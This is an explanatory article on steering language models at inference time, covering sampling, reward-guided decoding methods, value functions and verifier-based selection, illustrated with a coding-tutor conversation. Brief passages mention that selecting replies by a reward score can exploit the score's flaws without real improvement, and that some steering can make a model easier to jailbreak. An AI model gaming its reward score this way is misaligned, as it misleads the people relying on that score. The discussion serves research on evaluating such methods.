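# Steering Language Models at Inference Time in Multi-Turn Conversations with Guided Decoding and Verifier-Guided Search

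## What it means to steer a model while it runs

Steering a language model at inference time means influencing what it writes while it runs, without changing its weights, the billions of numbers that training produced. ("Inference" is the field's word for running a trained model.) A developer can adjust the probabilities from which software draws the next word, or have the model write several answers and let a second program, the verifier, choose among them. *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* (2026) describes this as a lightweight alternative to retraining that keeps the base model (the one being steered) frozen and changes only the decoding, the procedure that turns probabilities into text.

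Researchers developed most of these methods on tasks with one prompt and one answer, such as a maths problem. A conversation adds a person who reacts. Take a student on a programming course who has to write a function that receives a list of daily rainfall figures and returns the length of the longest dry spell. An assistant built on a language model helps over eight turns, where a turn is one reply by the assistant together with the student's message that follows it. The course forbids the assistant to write the function itself. At the end the student hands in the code, and the course runs tests on it that the student has not seen. (The example resembles a real tutoring system, which comes up again with the training of verifiers.)

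### From probabilities to text

A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For the text so far, $c$, the model computes a number $u_v$, the logit, for every token $v$ in its vocabulary. The softmax formula turns these numbers into probabilities:

$$p(v \mid c) = \frac{\exp(u_v/\tau)}{\sum_{w} \exp(u_w/\tau)}$$

The sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and $\tau$ is a setting called the temperature. Software picks one token, appends it to the text and runs the model on the longer text. It repeats these steps until the model produces an end marker or the reply reaches a length limit.

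Greedy decoding, the simplest way to pick the next token, always takes the most probable one. Xiao and Zhu (2026) point out in *Foundations of Large Language Models* that this is fast but misses good sentences that begin with a less likely word. Greedy decoding also gives the same output for the same input, so sixteen attempts at a reply would all be identical. Sampling avoids this by drawing the next token at random, in proportion to the probabilities.

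Suppose the assistant has written "Your loop never counts the last" and the next token can only be "spell", with a logit of 2, "day", with 1, or "item", with 0. At a temperature of 1, their probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 raises "spell" to 0.87. Raising it to 2 flattens the distribution, so "spell" drops to 0.51 and "item" rises to 0.19. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least $p$, then rescales those probabilities to sum to 1. With $p = 0.9$ and the temperature back at 1, "spell" and "day" together reach 0.91, so "item" is dropped and the other two end up at 0.73 and 0.27. The number of tokens kept depends on the distribution, whereas top-k sampling always keeps the $k$ most probable tokens.

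### What each kind of steering needs

Decoding is one of several places where a developer can intervene. *AI Steerability 360*, a software toolkit from IBM (Miehling, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2026), sorts steering methods by which of four places they act on: the prompt, the weights, the activations (the intermediate numbers inside the model as it runs) or the output. For someone building a system, the practical differences are roughly as follows, with the output methods split in two.

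| Way of steering | Access it needs | Where the cost falls | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Finished text only | A longer input on every request | Edit the prompt |
| Retraining | Weights and gradients | Data and computation up front | Restore the old weights or train again |
| Steering activations | The model's internal numbers | A little on every token | Switch it off |
| Guided decoding | Token probabilities, and a way to alter them | Extra scoring during generation | Switch it off |
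| Selection by a verifier | Finished text only, if it compares whole replies | Several candidates for each reply, plus scoring | Switch it off |

*Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of methods that work on a model's internals, finds that changing the weights gives the strongest and most persistent control but takes much more compute. It recommends inference-time methods where low compute use and easy deployment matter most. The survey also warns that some activation methods improve surface behaviour but do worse on robustness, and may even make a model easier to jailbreak, that is, to talk out of its safety training. Its comparison concerns activations, so it applies only loosely to decoding, but the point about persistence still holds because a decoding rule acts only where someone applies it.

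Steering is not always lighter than retraining, because retraining takes a lot of compute once, while selecting among candidates takes extra compute on every reply. If the coding assistant generates sixteen candidates per turn, the base model writes 128 replies over an eight-turn conversation, and the student reads eight of them. *From Outcomes to Processes* (2025) calls the delay and memory use prohibitive as the number of candidates grows. Retraining therefore suits heavy, stable traffic. Inference-time steering makes more sense when the requirements keep changing, for instance when each course has its own rule about how much help the assistant may give.

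Stronger steering is also not always better. Miehling and colleagues tested a method that amplifies a model's attention to the instructions in its prompt, using a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, and varying the strength setting from 5 to 30. The best results came at about 10 to 15. Beyond that, response quality fell, and so did instruction following, which the method was meant to improve. This is one method on one small model, but it is a good reason to tune any strength setting by experiment. The same team found that combining this method with a search over outputs gave a better balance of truthful and informative answers than either did alone, so approaches from different rows of the table can be used together.

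The choice of method often depends on how much access a developer has to the model. A developer who runs an open-weight model on their own machines can use every method in the table. Customers of a closed model can use only what the provider offers, which may be less than it used to be. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.2*, that model accepts temperature, top-p and requests for token probabilities only when its reasoning effort is set to "none"; with any other setting, such a request returns an error. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models, documents that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 no longer supports temperature, top-p or top-k and ignores them. Neither model is its maker's newest, and these settings change between releases, so developers need to check the current documentation. A provider that reveals token probabilities may still not let customers alter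 them. Prompting and selection among whole replies still work under all of these restrictions, although losing the temperature setting removes one easy way to make the candidate replies differ.

### Guided decoding and selection

*Sailing by the Stars* (Wu, 2025), a survey of how developers use reward signals, divides inference-time methods into reward-guided decoding and "generate-then-rank". Neither changes the model's parameters.

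In guided decoding, a score from outside the base model raises the probability of some next tokens and lowers that of others. For the coding assistant, the score might make the model less likely to start a block of finished code. *Steering Language Models Before They Speak* (2026) notes that established methods of this kind get the score from auxiliary models, which have to be trained.

Selection leaves the base model's probabilities unchanged. The model writes several candidates, and the verifier scores them. Best-of-N keeps the highest-scoring of N complete candidates, while tree search explores branching continuations and spends more effort on the promising ones. Tree search fits under selection at least as well as under guided decoding, since the verifier still chooses among continuations that the base model wrote unaided. Wu classifies it as guided decoding because the scores direct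 the text before it is complete.

The main limit of selection is that it can only choose among candidates the base model can produce, as *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* observes. If the model writes out the finished function in all sixteen attempts, the verifier has nothing acceptable to pick. Guided decoding can lead the base model into text it would seldom write on its own, but it needs deeper access to the model.

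"Verifier" here includes both programs that run tests on code and reward models, which learn, usually from human preferences, to predict how good a complete response is. Any such score is imperfect. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) discusses how selecting responses by their score can exploit its weaknesses, raising the estimated reward without a real improvement.

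"Guided decoding" also has a narrower meaning, which causes confusion. The *Structured Output Guide* in the documentation for vLLM, a widely used open-source program for running language models, uses it as another name for structured output, which means forcing the text into a valid format such as JSON, a format programs use to exchange data. At each step, the software gives zero probability to every token that would break the format and samples from the rest. vLLM's *Structured Outputs* lists the formats developers can impose, including a fixed set of choices, a text pattern, a JSON schema and a formal grammar. vLLM has since replaced setting names such as "guided_json" with "structured_outputs", and version 0.12.0 removed the old ones. Providers of closed models can offer this too. GPT-5.2, for example, accepts a grammar for the text it sends to a developer's tools. Constraining the format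 is useful, but a hint to the student can be valid JSON and still be wrong about the bug.

### Reward for a finished text, value for an unfinished one

A reward model takes a prompt $x$ and a complete response $y$ and returns a number $r(x, y)$. Xiao and Zhu describe the usual training: people compare pairs of responses, and the model learns scores such that

$$P(y_a \text{ preferred to } y_b \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\big(-(r(x,y_a) - r(x,y_b))\big)}$$

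If one response scores one point higher than another, there is thus a 73% chance that people prefer it. The formula uses only the difference between the two scores, so adding the same constant to every score for a given prompt does not change the predicted preferences. This training alone therefore does not ensure that scores from the second and sixth turns of a conversation are comparable.

An ordinary reward model is also trained on complete responses, but steering during generation requires scoring incomplete ones. "Your loop is wrong" could be the start of an excellent explanation or an entire rude reply. The reward model still gives the fragment a score, and *From Outcomes to Processes* shows how inaccurate scores for partial text can lead a search to a bad final response.

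What the search needs is a value function, an estimate of the final outcome to be expected from an unfinished text. If $z$ stands for the rest of the response and $\pi$ for whatever writes it, the value of a fragment $c$ is

$$V^{\pi}(c) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \pi(\cdot \mid c)}\,[\,r(c, z)\,]$$

or in words, the average reward over all the ways in which $\pi$ might finish. The superscript matters. A promising opening is worth less in the hands of a weak base model that will botch the ending, so a value function learned with one model need not be right for another.

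### A conversation as a decision problem

The same distinction applies on a larger scale once a person replies. *Regressing the Relative Future* (Gao, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) treats a conversation as a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical description of decisions made in sequence. Its parts map onto the coding session as follows.

- The state $s_t = (x_1, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}, x_t)$ is the history: every message $x$ from the student and every reply $y$ from the assistant, up to the student's latest message.
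- The action $y_t$ is the assistant's next reply, and the policy $\pi$ is the rule that produces it, which includes the base model and any steering on top.
- The transition is the student's answer, $x_{t+1} \sim P(\cdot \mid s_t, y_t)$. It is random, because the same hint can draw different answers.
- The reward $r(s_{H+1})$ comes after the last of $H$ turns. Here $H = 8$, and the reward is 1 if the submitted code passes the tests and 0 if it fails.

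The worth of a reply is then the reward to be expected if the assistant sends it and carries on as usual:

$$Q^{\pi}(s_t, y_t) = \mathbb{E}\,[\,r(s_{H+1}) \mid s_t, y_t, \pi\,]$$

An example with invented numbers shows the effect. The student's draft has two bugs: it misses a dry spell that lasts to the end of the list, and it crashes on an empty list. The student asks about the missed spell. The assistant could name the line to add after the loop. If 30% of students see why the line helps and then pass the tests 90% of the time, while the other 70% paste it in, move on and pass 40% of the time, the expected reward is 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.55. The assistant could instead ask the student to trace the code by hand on a list that ends with three dry days. If 60% find the fault themselves and then pass 90% of the time, while the other 40% get stuck and pass half the time, the expected reward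 is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.74. A reward model that sees only the reply could easily score the direct answer higher, because it addresses exactly what the student asked.

Rewards can arrive before the conversation ends. *Iterative Policy Optimization* (2025) considers customer conversations in which a reward, such as for a resolved issue or a purchase, can come after any customer message. The value is then the expected sum of later rewards, usually with a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that makes distant rewards count for less.

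The history also leaves out some of what matters. *Beyond Single-Turn* (Li, Shen and colleagues, 2025), a survey of research on multi-turn interaction, adds a hidden state that includes the user's goals and the progress of the task. What the student has understood is part of that hidden state. The transcript still works as the state if we average over all the students who might have written those messages, but students with very different levels of understanding might write "thanks, got it".

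*Multi-Step Alignment as Markov Games* (2025) shows that the same notation can describe generation token by token. If each action is a single token and each user message between actions is empty, writing one answer becomes a decision process whose length is the number of tokens. While writing an answer, the assistant can discard a half-written candidate and lose only the computation, because nobody has read it. Once the student has read a reply, it is part of the history. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of that field, lists the difficulties of acting in such an outside environment: the effects of an action are typically unknown and may be random, the reward may come late, and some actions are irreversible.

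When $H = 1$ and the response itself earns the score, a good reward model is a sufficient verifier, because nothing follows the response and its expected outcome is simply its reward. Theorists call this case a contextual bandit. It is the setting of a static task, with a fixed prompt, one final answer and nobody else acting in between. A task with several turns can still be largely static. Li and colleagues put MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn dialogues, in this category because the second user message is the same whatever the model wrote in reply to the first.

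## Changing the probabilities of the next words

Developers change token probabilities to make the base model write higher-scoring replies without losing what it already does well. These aims conflict because any score covers only part of what makes a reply good. For instance, a harmlessness score may not measure grammar, which the base model's own probabilities keep correct. Most guided decoding methods aim for the same mathematical compromise between raising the score and staying close to the base model. They differ mainly in how they obtain the value of an unfinished text, which this compromise requires.

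### The target distribution

Let $p(y \mid x)$ be the probability that the base model answers prompt $x$ with reply $y$, and $\pi(y \mid x)$ the probability after steering. The usual measure of the distance between them is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$D(\pi \,\|\, p) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{p(y \mid x)}\right]$$

It is zero when the two agree and grows as the steered system writes more replies that the base model would rarely write. The compromise is the $\pi$ that maximises

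$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[\,r(x,y)\,] - \beta\, D(\pi \,\|\, p)$$

where $r$ is the reward and $\beta$ the price of moving away from the base model. Xu, Sehwag and colleagues (2024), in *GenARM*, build on the known solution:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{p(y \mid x)\, \exp\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)}{Z(x)}$$

$Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. $\pi^*$ is the best choice because the objective can be rewritten as $\beta \log Z(x) - \beta D(\pi \| \pi^*)$, where only the second term depends on $\pi$. That term reaches its maximum, zero, when $\pi = \pi^*$.

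Statisticians call this exponential tilting. It multiplies each reply's base probability by a factor that grows exponentially with the reply's reward. One extra point of reward multiplies a reply's odds by about 7 when $\beta$ is 0.5 and by about 22,000 when $\beta$ is 0.1.

### Why each unfinished text needs a value

Nobody can list every possible reply and tilt the list, so the software has to steer one token at a time. Adding up $\pi^*$ over all replies that begin with the text $c$ (prompt included) followed by token $v$ gives the exact rule:

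$$\pi^*(v \mid c) \propto p(v \mid c)\, \exp\big(V_\beta(c,v)/\beta\big), \qquad V_\beta(c) = \beta \log \mathbb{E}_{z \sim p(\cdot \mid c)}\big[\exp(r(c,z)/\beta)\big]$$

Here $z$ is the rest of the reply. $V_\beta$ is like the value function $V$, but it gives good endings extra weight because later steering will favour them. It approaches $V$, the plain average reward, when $\beta$ is very large, and the reward of the best possible ending when $\beta$ is very small.

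In practice, most methods use the plain average $V$. Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, prove that $p(v \mid c)\exp(V(c,v)/\beta)$, rescaled to sum to 1, is optimal for a narrower problem. At each token, the system trades the expected reward, assuming that the unsteered base model writes the rest, against the divergence caused by that one token. (They write $\lambda$ for $1/\beta$. Other papers call the multiplier $\beta$, so a "high beta" can mean strong or weak steering. All values of $\beta$ given here follow the definition above, where a low one means strong steering.)

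Either way, the rule needs a score for every text that the next token might produce, but an ordinary reward model has only learned to score complete replies. The brute-force solution is to complete the reply after each candidate token and score the result. Xu and colleagues timed a method of this kind, Transfer-Q, which tries ten candidates for each token and stops each completion after 20 more tokens to save time. It took 131 seconds to generate 128 tokens on one graphics card, while their own method took 7 seconds.

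### A worked example

Suppose the coding assistant's reply to the student can only start with "Here", "Try" or "Which". "Here" usually leads to "Here is the corrected function", which the course forbids. "Try" leads to a suggestion to trace the code by hand, and "Which" leads to a question about the loop. If the reward is 1 for a reply that helps without giving away the function and 0 for any other, the value of each word is the probability that a reply starting with it earns the reward.

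| First word | Base probability | Value | Steered, β = 0.5 | Steered, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Here | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.30 | 0.003 |
| Try | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Which | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.20 | 0.47 |

At $\beta = 0.5$, the weights are $0.6 \times e^{0.4} \approx 0.90$, $0.3 \times e^{1.6} \approx 1.49$ and $0.1 \times e^{1.8} \approx 0.60$. Dividing each weight by their sum gives the fourth column. If the base model writes the rest, the expected reward rises from 0.45 without steering to 0.64, and the divergence for this one token is 0.19. At $\beta = 0.1$, the expected reward is 0.85 and the divergence is 1.01.

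The stronger setting looks better only if the values are accurate. It raises the probability of opening with "Which" from 0.1 under the base model to 0.47. If the value function overrates that word by 0.1 and returns 1.0, the probability rises to 0.71. At $\beta = 0.5$, the same error raises it only from 0.20 to 0.24. Errors are also most likely for rare tokens, because the training data contain few examples of what follows them.

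Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues (2026) prove in *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* that if no value is off by more than $\eta$, the errors can move at most $\tanh(\eta/2\beta)$ of the total probability from some tokens to others. For errors of up to 0.1, this limit is 10% at $\beta = 0.5$ and 46% at $\beta = 0.1$.

### Classifiers as a source of values

In 2020 Sumanth Dathathri and colleagues introduced the earliest of these methods, Plug and Play Language Models (PPLM). Instead of token values, it needs only a small classifier that recognises an attribute, such as positive sentiment, from the base model's internal numbers. At every token, the software calculates which change to those numbers would raise the classifier's output, makes the change and recomputes the next-token probabilities. This takes two forward passes and one backward pass through the base model.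 In *Reward-Augmented Decoding*, Deng and Raffel (2023) estimate that this is four times the normal computation, whatever the model's size.

It also achieved little in their comparison. They gave GPT-2 Large prompts from a standard toxicity test and drew 25 short continuations of each. Without steering, at least one continuation was toxic for 25.7% of prompts, and with PPLM for 24.0%. Meanwhile perplexity, a measure of how improbable another language model finds the text, rose from 11 to 33. (Lower perplexity usually means more fluent text.)

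Two methods from 2021 used Bayes' rule instead. If $a$ is the wanted attribute, then

$$p(v \mid c, a) \propto p(v \mid c)\, P(a \mid c, v)$$

This is the exact token rule for $\beta = 1$ and a reward of $\log P(a \mid \text{finished text})$. A classifier can supply the missing value if it predicts how the finished text will turn out rather than judging only the fragment. FUDGE, by Kevin Yang and Dan Klein, trains a classifier on the beginnings of texts to make this prediction. GeDi, by Ben Krause and colleagues, runs a small language model twice, once for the wanted attribute and once for its opposite, and compares the two predictions for all possible next tokens at once. In Deng and Raffel's comparison, GeDi cut the toxic rate to 5.5%, but perplexity rose to 60.

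Deng and Raffel's own method trains a small reward model, GPT-2 Small, on two million comments that people had rated for toxicity. The model learns to predict a whole comment's rating from each partial version of it, and later positions count for more in the training loss. During generation, it scores the text so far with each of the base model's 20 or 50 most probable next tokens added, and the software adjusts those tokens' probabilities according to the scores. Because the reward model reads only from left to right, the software can reuse its earlier calculations and process only the new token. With 20 candidates, generation took 3.4 times as much computation as usual for GPT-2 Large but only 3% more for LLaMA 65B, because the reward model is tiny by comparison.

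The token rule requires a prediction of what the base model will write next, but the ratings describe comments that people wrote. A phrase that usually leads to an insult on a web forum may lead to harmless text when the base model continues it.

### Skipping the training: ARGS

*ARGS* (Khanov, Burapacheep and Li, 2024) applies an ordinary reward model to the unfinished reply, without any new training. For each of the $k$ most probable tokens, the software adds $w$ times the reward of the extended text to the base model's score, then picks the token with the highest sum or samples from the $k$ tokens. On prompts from HH-RLHF, a public set of conversations in which people marked the more helpful and harmless of two replies, this raised the average reward by 19.6% over greedy decoding. GPT-4 preferred the steered reply or called a tie in 64.3% of comparisons.

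The first figure is weak evidence, since Khanov and colleagues used the same reward model to steer the replies and to score them. The replies were also at most 128 tokens long. When Xu and colleagues ran ARGS on a benchmark of general instructions, it did poorly at long replies, often producing gibberish as they went on. Unreliable reward model scores for partial replies would explain this, because each badly chosen token becomes part of the text used to choose the next one.

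### Learning the value: Controlled Decoding

Mudgal and colleagues train a value function for the base model they want to steer. One of their two training methods follows FUDGE. The base model writes complete replies, the reward model scores them, and the value function learns to predict the final reward from each partial reply. A single reply is a noisy sample of the possible continuations, but the noise averages out over many replies. They prove that, under suitable conditions, this training converges to the same solution as training on the true values.

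The second way, CD-Q, uses the fact that a text's value is the average of the values one token later, weighted by the base model's probabilities. It trains the value function to match that average, computed from the function's own predictions, and uses the actual reward only at the end of the reply. The training replies can come from any source, but the base model still has to supply the probabilities.

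Mudgal and colleagues then compared two ways to use the result. The token-wise method uses it to adjust the probability of each next token. In the block-wise method, the base model writes $K$ continuations of $M$ tokens without steering, the software keeps the one with the highest value, and the process repeats. The block-wise method lies between guided decoding and best-of-N. It lets the user start reading after $M$ tokens, whereas best-of-N has to finish all the replies first.

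With a very small model, PaLM 2-XXS, block-wise steering substantially improved helpfulness and harmlessness, while token-wise steering improved them only a little. Longer blocks gave a better trade-off, up to the maximum tested size of 32 tokens. Neither method matched best-of-N on this task. But when the reward was the length of the reply, block-wise CD-Q with six candidates did about as well as best-of-N with 50.

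The token-wise results may have been disappointing partly because the value function was inaccurate. On pairs of complete replies, its scores matched people's preferences 63% of the time, compared with 71% for the reward model used to train it. Complete replies are also easier to judge than the partial replies it scores during decoding. Scoring blocks instead of single tokens gives the value function more text to work with and fewer chances to make a mistake.

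The value function carried over to two other PaLM 2 models without retraining and performed about as well as best-of-N on them. This was not guaranteed, because in theory a value function is specific to the model that will finish the text. Such transfer is useful to anyone who expects to replace the base model every few months, although all these models came from one family.

### GenARM: a reward for every token

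Xu and colleagues change the form of the reward model. Theirs is itself a language model, with next-token probabilities $q$, and the reward of a reply is the sum $\sum_t \log q(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$ over its tokens. They train it on the usual pairs of preferred and rejected replies, so that the preferred reply gets the higher sum. The rule for the next token is then

$$\pi(v \mid c) \propto p(v \mid c)\; q(v \mid c)^{1/\beta}$$

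One pass through each model gives scores for the whole vocabulary, so there is no need to try out candidates. This explains the 7 seconds mentioned earlier.

They prove that this form loses no generality, because subtracting a constant for each prompt turns any reward into a log-probability and leaves the predicted preferences unchanged. But the proof concerns whole replies, and the rule rescales the probabilities at every token, which generally gives a different distribution from rescaling once over complete replies. The rule therefore approximates $\pi^*$, and experiments are needed to measure how closely.

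On 300 HH-RLHF prompts with LLaMA-7B, GPT-4 preferred GenARM's responses to ARGS's in 65% of comparisons and ARGS's in 26%. Against the same model retrained with direct preference optimisation (DPO), a standard method, GenARM won 48% of comparisons and lost 45%. A reward model with 7 billion parameters could also steer a base model with 70 billion, recovering more than 70% of the improvement that DPO achieved by retraining the larger model.

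### Searching over tokens

A value function evaluates the text one token ahead, but a search can evaluate longer continuations. PPL-MCTS, by Antoine Chaffin and colleagues, used a classifier to guide such a search. *Don't throw away your value model!* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2023) instead used a value model left over from retraining the language model with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common reinforcement-learning method. PPO trains the value model alongside the language model, and developers usually discard it afterwards. It is better suited to guiding the search than a classifier because it has learned to score unfinished texts written by the same language model that will finish them.

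For each token, their method, PPO-MCTS, runs a number of simulations on a tree of possible continuations. From a text $s$, it moves to the next token $a$ with the highest

$$Q(s,a) + C\, p(a \mid s)\, \frac{\sqrt{N(s)}}{1 + N(s,a)}$$

where $Q$ is the current estimate of the token's worth, $N$ counts earlier visits and $C$ is a constant. The second term directs the search to probable tokens that it has seldom tried. On reaching a new text, the value model scores it, and the software updates the estimates along the path. After the last simulation it picks the next token according to the visit counts.

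The search succeeded 34 percentage points more often than sampling from the same PPO-trained model when the task was to continue a gloomy prompt cheerfully, and 26 points more often when the task was the reverse. Picking the best of 50 samples with the same value model hardly helped. For chatbot replies, the search raised the win rate with human judges by only 5 points. That is a small gain for the computation required in a live conversation, since each simulation runs both models and a 200-token reply needs a new round of simulations for each token.

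### Training on steered text

Steering produces text that the base model seldom writes, so a value function trained on the base model's own replies has little training data for it. *Evolutionary Guided Decoding* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with Iterative Value Refinement. The base model writes four replies to each training prompt, the reward model scores them, and the value function learns from every prefix of each reply, as in FUDGE. The new value function then steers the base model (at $\beta = 0.5$) as it writes a second set of replies, which are used in a second round of training.

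The main dialogue experiment steered Llama-3-8B with a value function of about a billion parameters. GPT-4 rated the steered replies better than the base model's in 77.5% of cases, compared with 64.9% for FUDGE-style training and 72.5% for DPO. The team estimated that training the value function took half as much computation as DPO but eight times as much as FUDGE.

In a separate test, the system kept several partial replies at once and extended the most valuable ones. The average reward was 2.8 after training on four replies per prompt and 3.1 with the steered second round, and a third round added little.

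They call this task "multi-turn dialogue", but no user responds to the model. The model receives the fixed history of an HH-RLHF conversation and writes one reply of at most 128 tokens, which the reward model or GPT-4 then judges. The experiment therefore shows that the method can improve the next reply in a conversation, but it does not test whether eight such replies in a row would help the student more. The same is true of the HH-RLHF results of ARGS and GenARM. In all three methods, the value covers only the rest of the current reply.

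The team also found that using the value function to adjust only every fourth token worked about as well in dialogue as adjusting every token, which took 4.4 times as long.

### Leaving good replies alone

Tilting changes the probabilities at every token, even in replies that would have been fine without it. Einbinder and colleagues replace the tilt with a filter. The value $V$ is now the probability that the finished reply will be safe. The filter removes every token whose value falls below a threshold $c$ and rescales the probabilities of the rest. In the example above, a threshold of 0.5 removes "Here" and leaves "Try" and "Which" at 0.75 and 0.25. Overestimating the value of "Which" by 0.1 now makes no difference, because an error matters only if it moves a token's value across the threshold.

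The filter also allows a guarantee about needless interference. Let $\rho$ be the probability that the base model's reply to a given prompt is safe. Of the replies that would have been safe anyway, the share that ever dips below the threshold is at most

$$\frac{c}{1-c} \cdot \frac{1-\rho}{\rho}$$

with the second factor averaged over prompts. If $\rho$ is 0.9 throughout, a threshold of 0.3 disturbs at most 4.8% of safe replies and a threshold of 0.5 at most 11%. The proof tracks the odds $(1-V)/V$ that the reply will turn out unsafe. Among replies that end up safe, these odds stay level on average from token to token, and a classical result, Ville's inequality, limits how often such a quantity can ever climb far above its starting point.

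The bound assumes exact values. With a learned value function, the developer instead uses a separate collection of safe replies to set the threshold so that the filter interferes with no more than a chosen share of them. To generate each token, the software draws several candidates from the base model and accepts the first one that passes the filter. If none passes, it takes the one with the highest value.

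Einbinder and colleagues tested the filter with three modest-sized base models on three sets of safety prompts. The filter's replies were closer to the base model's than those from three tilting or reward-guided methods, and about as helpful at the same level of safety. On one set, PKU-SafeRLHF, 76% of the base model's replies were harmless. Controlled Decoding raised this to 79.5% and the filter to 93.5%. The model that judged the replies had also labelled the training data, which may inflate the scores of every method that uses those labels.

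They also added random noise to the values, and the filter beat Controlled Decoding in 14 of 15 settings, mostly because it started with higher scores. This is weaker evidence of robustness than it seems. Controlled Decoding ran at $\beta = 5$, a setting so weak that noise could hardly affect it, and its scores on PKU-SafeRLHF barely moved, while the filter's fell from 93.5% to between 85% and 92%.

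*Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* limits interference in another way, by intervening only where the base model's next token is uncertain. The software measures the entropy of the next-token distribution, which is high when many tokens have similar probabilities. When the entropy exceeds a set level, the software uses the reward model's gradient to calculate which token would raise the reward most, inserts that token and lets the base model continue. It repeats this a few times for each stretch of text and keeps the version with the highest reward.

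With Llama-3.1-8B, the method cut the share of harmful requests that succeeded under an attack from 54.0% to 26.2%, while best-of-N with 64 candidates cut it to 34.3%. Accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a set of hard exam questions, rose from 44.1% to 54.0%, but best-of-N came close, at 52.5%. The safety gain was much smaller with a 3-billion-parameter model, where attack success fell from 67.8% to 59.4%. With only the gradient removed, attacks on the larger model succeeded 38% of the time, so the inserted tokens do contribute. The reward model still scores unfinished text, as in ARGS. The method does not supply the missing value, but it relies on the reward model's scores less often, at roughly one token in ten.

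### Choosing a method and a strength

The choice of method depends first on how much access a developer has to the model. PPLM and the value-filtering experiments use the base model's internal numbers, so they suit open-weight models. Deng and Raffel's method and GenARM need only the next-token probabilities and a way to adjust them before each token is chosen. If a provider returns the top probabilities but does not let customers alter them, a developer could still draw each token on their own machine and send the longer text back, though this takes one request per token. Block-wise selection needs no probabilities, so it works with any service that can continue a half-written reply and stop after a set number of tokens.

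Deng and Raffel suspect that their method performed worse on LLaMA than on GPT-2 because the reward model, a GPT-2, splits text into different tokens than LLaMA does. They recommend using a small model from the base model's own family as the reward model.

There is no generally correct $\beta$, since doubling all rewards has the same effect as halving it. Only the differences between the candidates' values count. Where these are tiny, even a very small $\beta$ can be harmless, as Deng and Raffel's results for GPT-2 Large show:

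| β | Prompts with a toxic continuation | Perplexity | Distinct word pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 25.7% | 11.3 | 0.85 |
| 0.1 | 7.6% | 12.5 | 0.81 |
| 0.02 | 1.4% | 13.1 | 0.81 |
| 0.01 | 0.5% | 13.7 | 0.81 |
| 0.005 | 0.2% | 15.9 | 0.79 |
| 0.0033 | 0.1% | 20.0 | 0.76 |

Stronger steering greatly reduces toxicity with little loss of fluency until toxicity falls to about 0.01. The last two increases in steering strength reduce toxicity by another 0.4 percentage points but cause most of the loss of fluency.

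The tilting formula gives a rough starting point for $\beta$. An error of size $e$ in one token's value multiplies that token's odds by $\exp(e/\beta)$. If the value function is typically off by 0.1 and the developer can accept odds that are off by a factor of 1.5, then $\beta$ should be at least $0.1/\log 1.5 \approx 0.25$. It then makes sense to try several settings of $\beta$ and plot quality against divergence from the base model.

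Mudgal and colleagues kept the divergence of a whole reply below 10 because earlier work had found clear signs of overfitting beyond that point. Other papers report divergence per token, which is easy to misread because an average of 0.1 per token adds up to 10 over a reply of 100 tokens. Block-wise selection has no $\beta$, but its divergence is at most $\log K - (K-1)/K$ for each block. With six candidates per block and four blocks, the total is at most about 3.8.

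A developer cannot tell from the reward used for steering when steering has gone too far, so other measurements are needed. Replies may become repetitive or drift off topic. When Deng and Raffel steered LLaMA 65B at $\beta = 0.002$, the share of distinct word pairs fell from 0.80 to 0.70 and perplexity nearly tripled. In ARGS, replies became less similar to their prompts once the weight on the reward was too large, and eventually the reward itself fell. Mudgal and colleagues found that steering for helpfulness and harmlessness made replies longer. A penalty on length corrected this but also removed some of the improvement from steering.

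Steering can also make the text worse. In the gradient-guided experiments, a judge not used for steering gave SEA, which applies reward gradients to the whole reply, 7.3 for helpfulness and the unsteered model 8.0. An independent judge like this can catch such cases if the test replies are as long as the ones users will see. Many of the results above come from replies of 128 tokens or fewer, and Deng and Raffel's come from replies of only 20 tokens, while an explanation of a bug in the student's loop could easily take 300 tokens.

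## Choosing among candidates with a verifier

Before almost every reply, the coding assistant has to solve a problem with a checkable answer. It must find the bug in the student's function before it can give a good hint. Suppose it reasons privately about the code in eight steps and ends by naming the faulty line. A verifier can score the final diagnosis or each reasoning step.

### Scoring answers and scoring steps

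An outcome verifier estimates the probability that a complete solution is correct. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) trained one on solutions to maths problems that a program had marked by checking the final answer. These labels are easy to produce, but the program marks a solution correct even if it reaches the right answer through faulty reasoning. The coding assistant could likewise find the line that causes a bug but give the student a wrong explanation of why it fails.

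A step verifier, usually called a process reward model, estimates whether each step is correct given the problem and the steps before it. Many step verifiers are language models. In *Uncertainty-Aware Step-wise Verification with Generative Reward Models* (2025), for instance, a step's score is the probability the verifier assigns to a special token meaning "no error".

To compare whole solutions, the software has to combine each solution's step scores into one number. Lightman and colleagues multiply them, which gives the probability that every step is correct. Others take the lowest score. These methods can give very different comparisons. If one solution has eight steps scored 0.95, and another has seven scored 0.99 and one scored 0.7, their products are nearly equal (0.66 and 0.65), but the first has a much higher lowest score (0.95 against 0.7). Multiplying also penalises long solutions,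 since each extra step can only lower the product.

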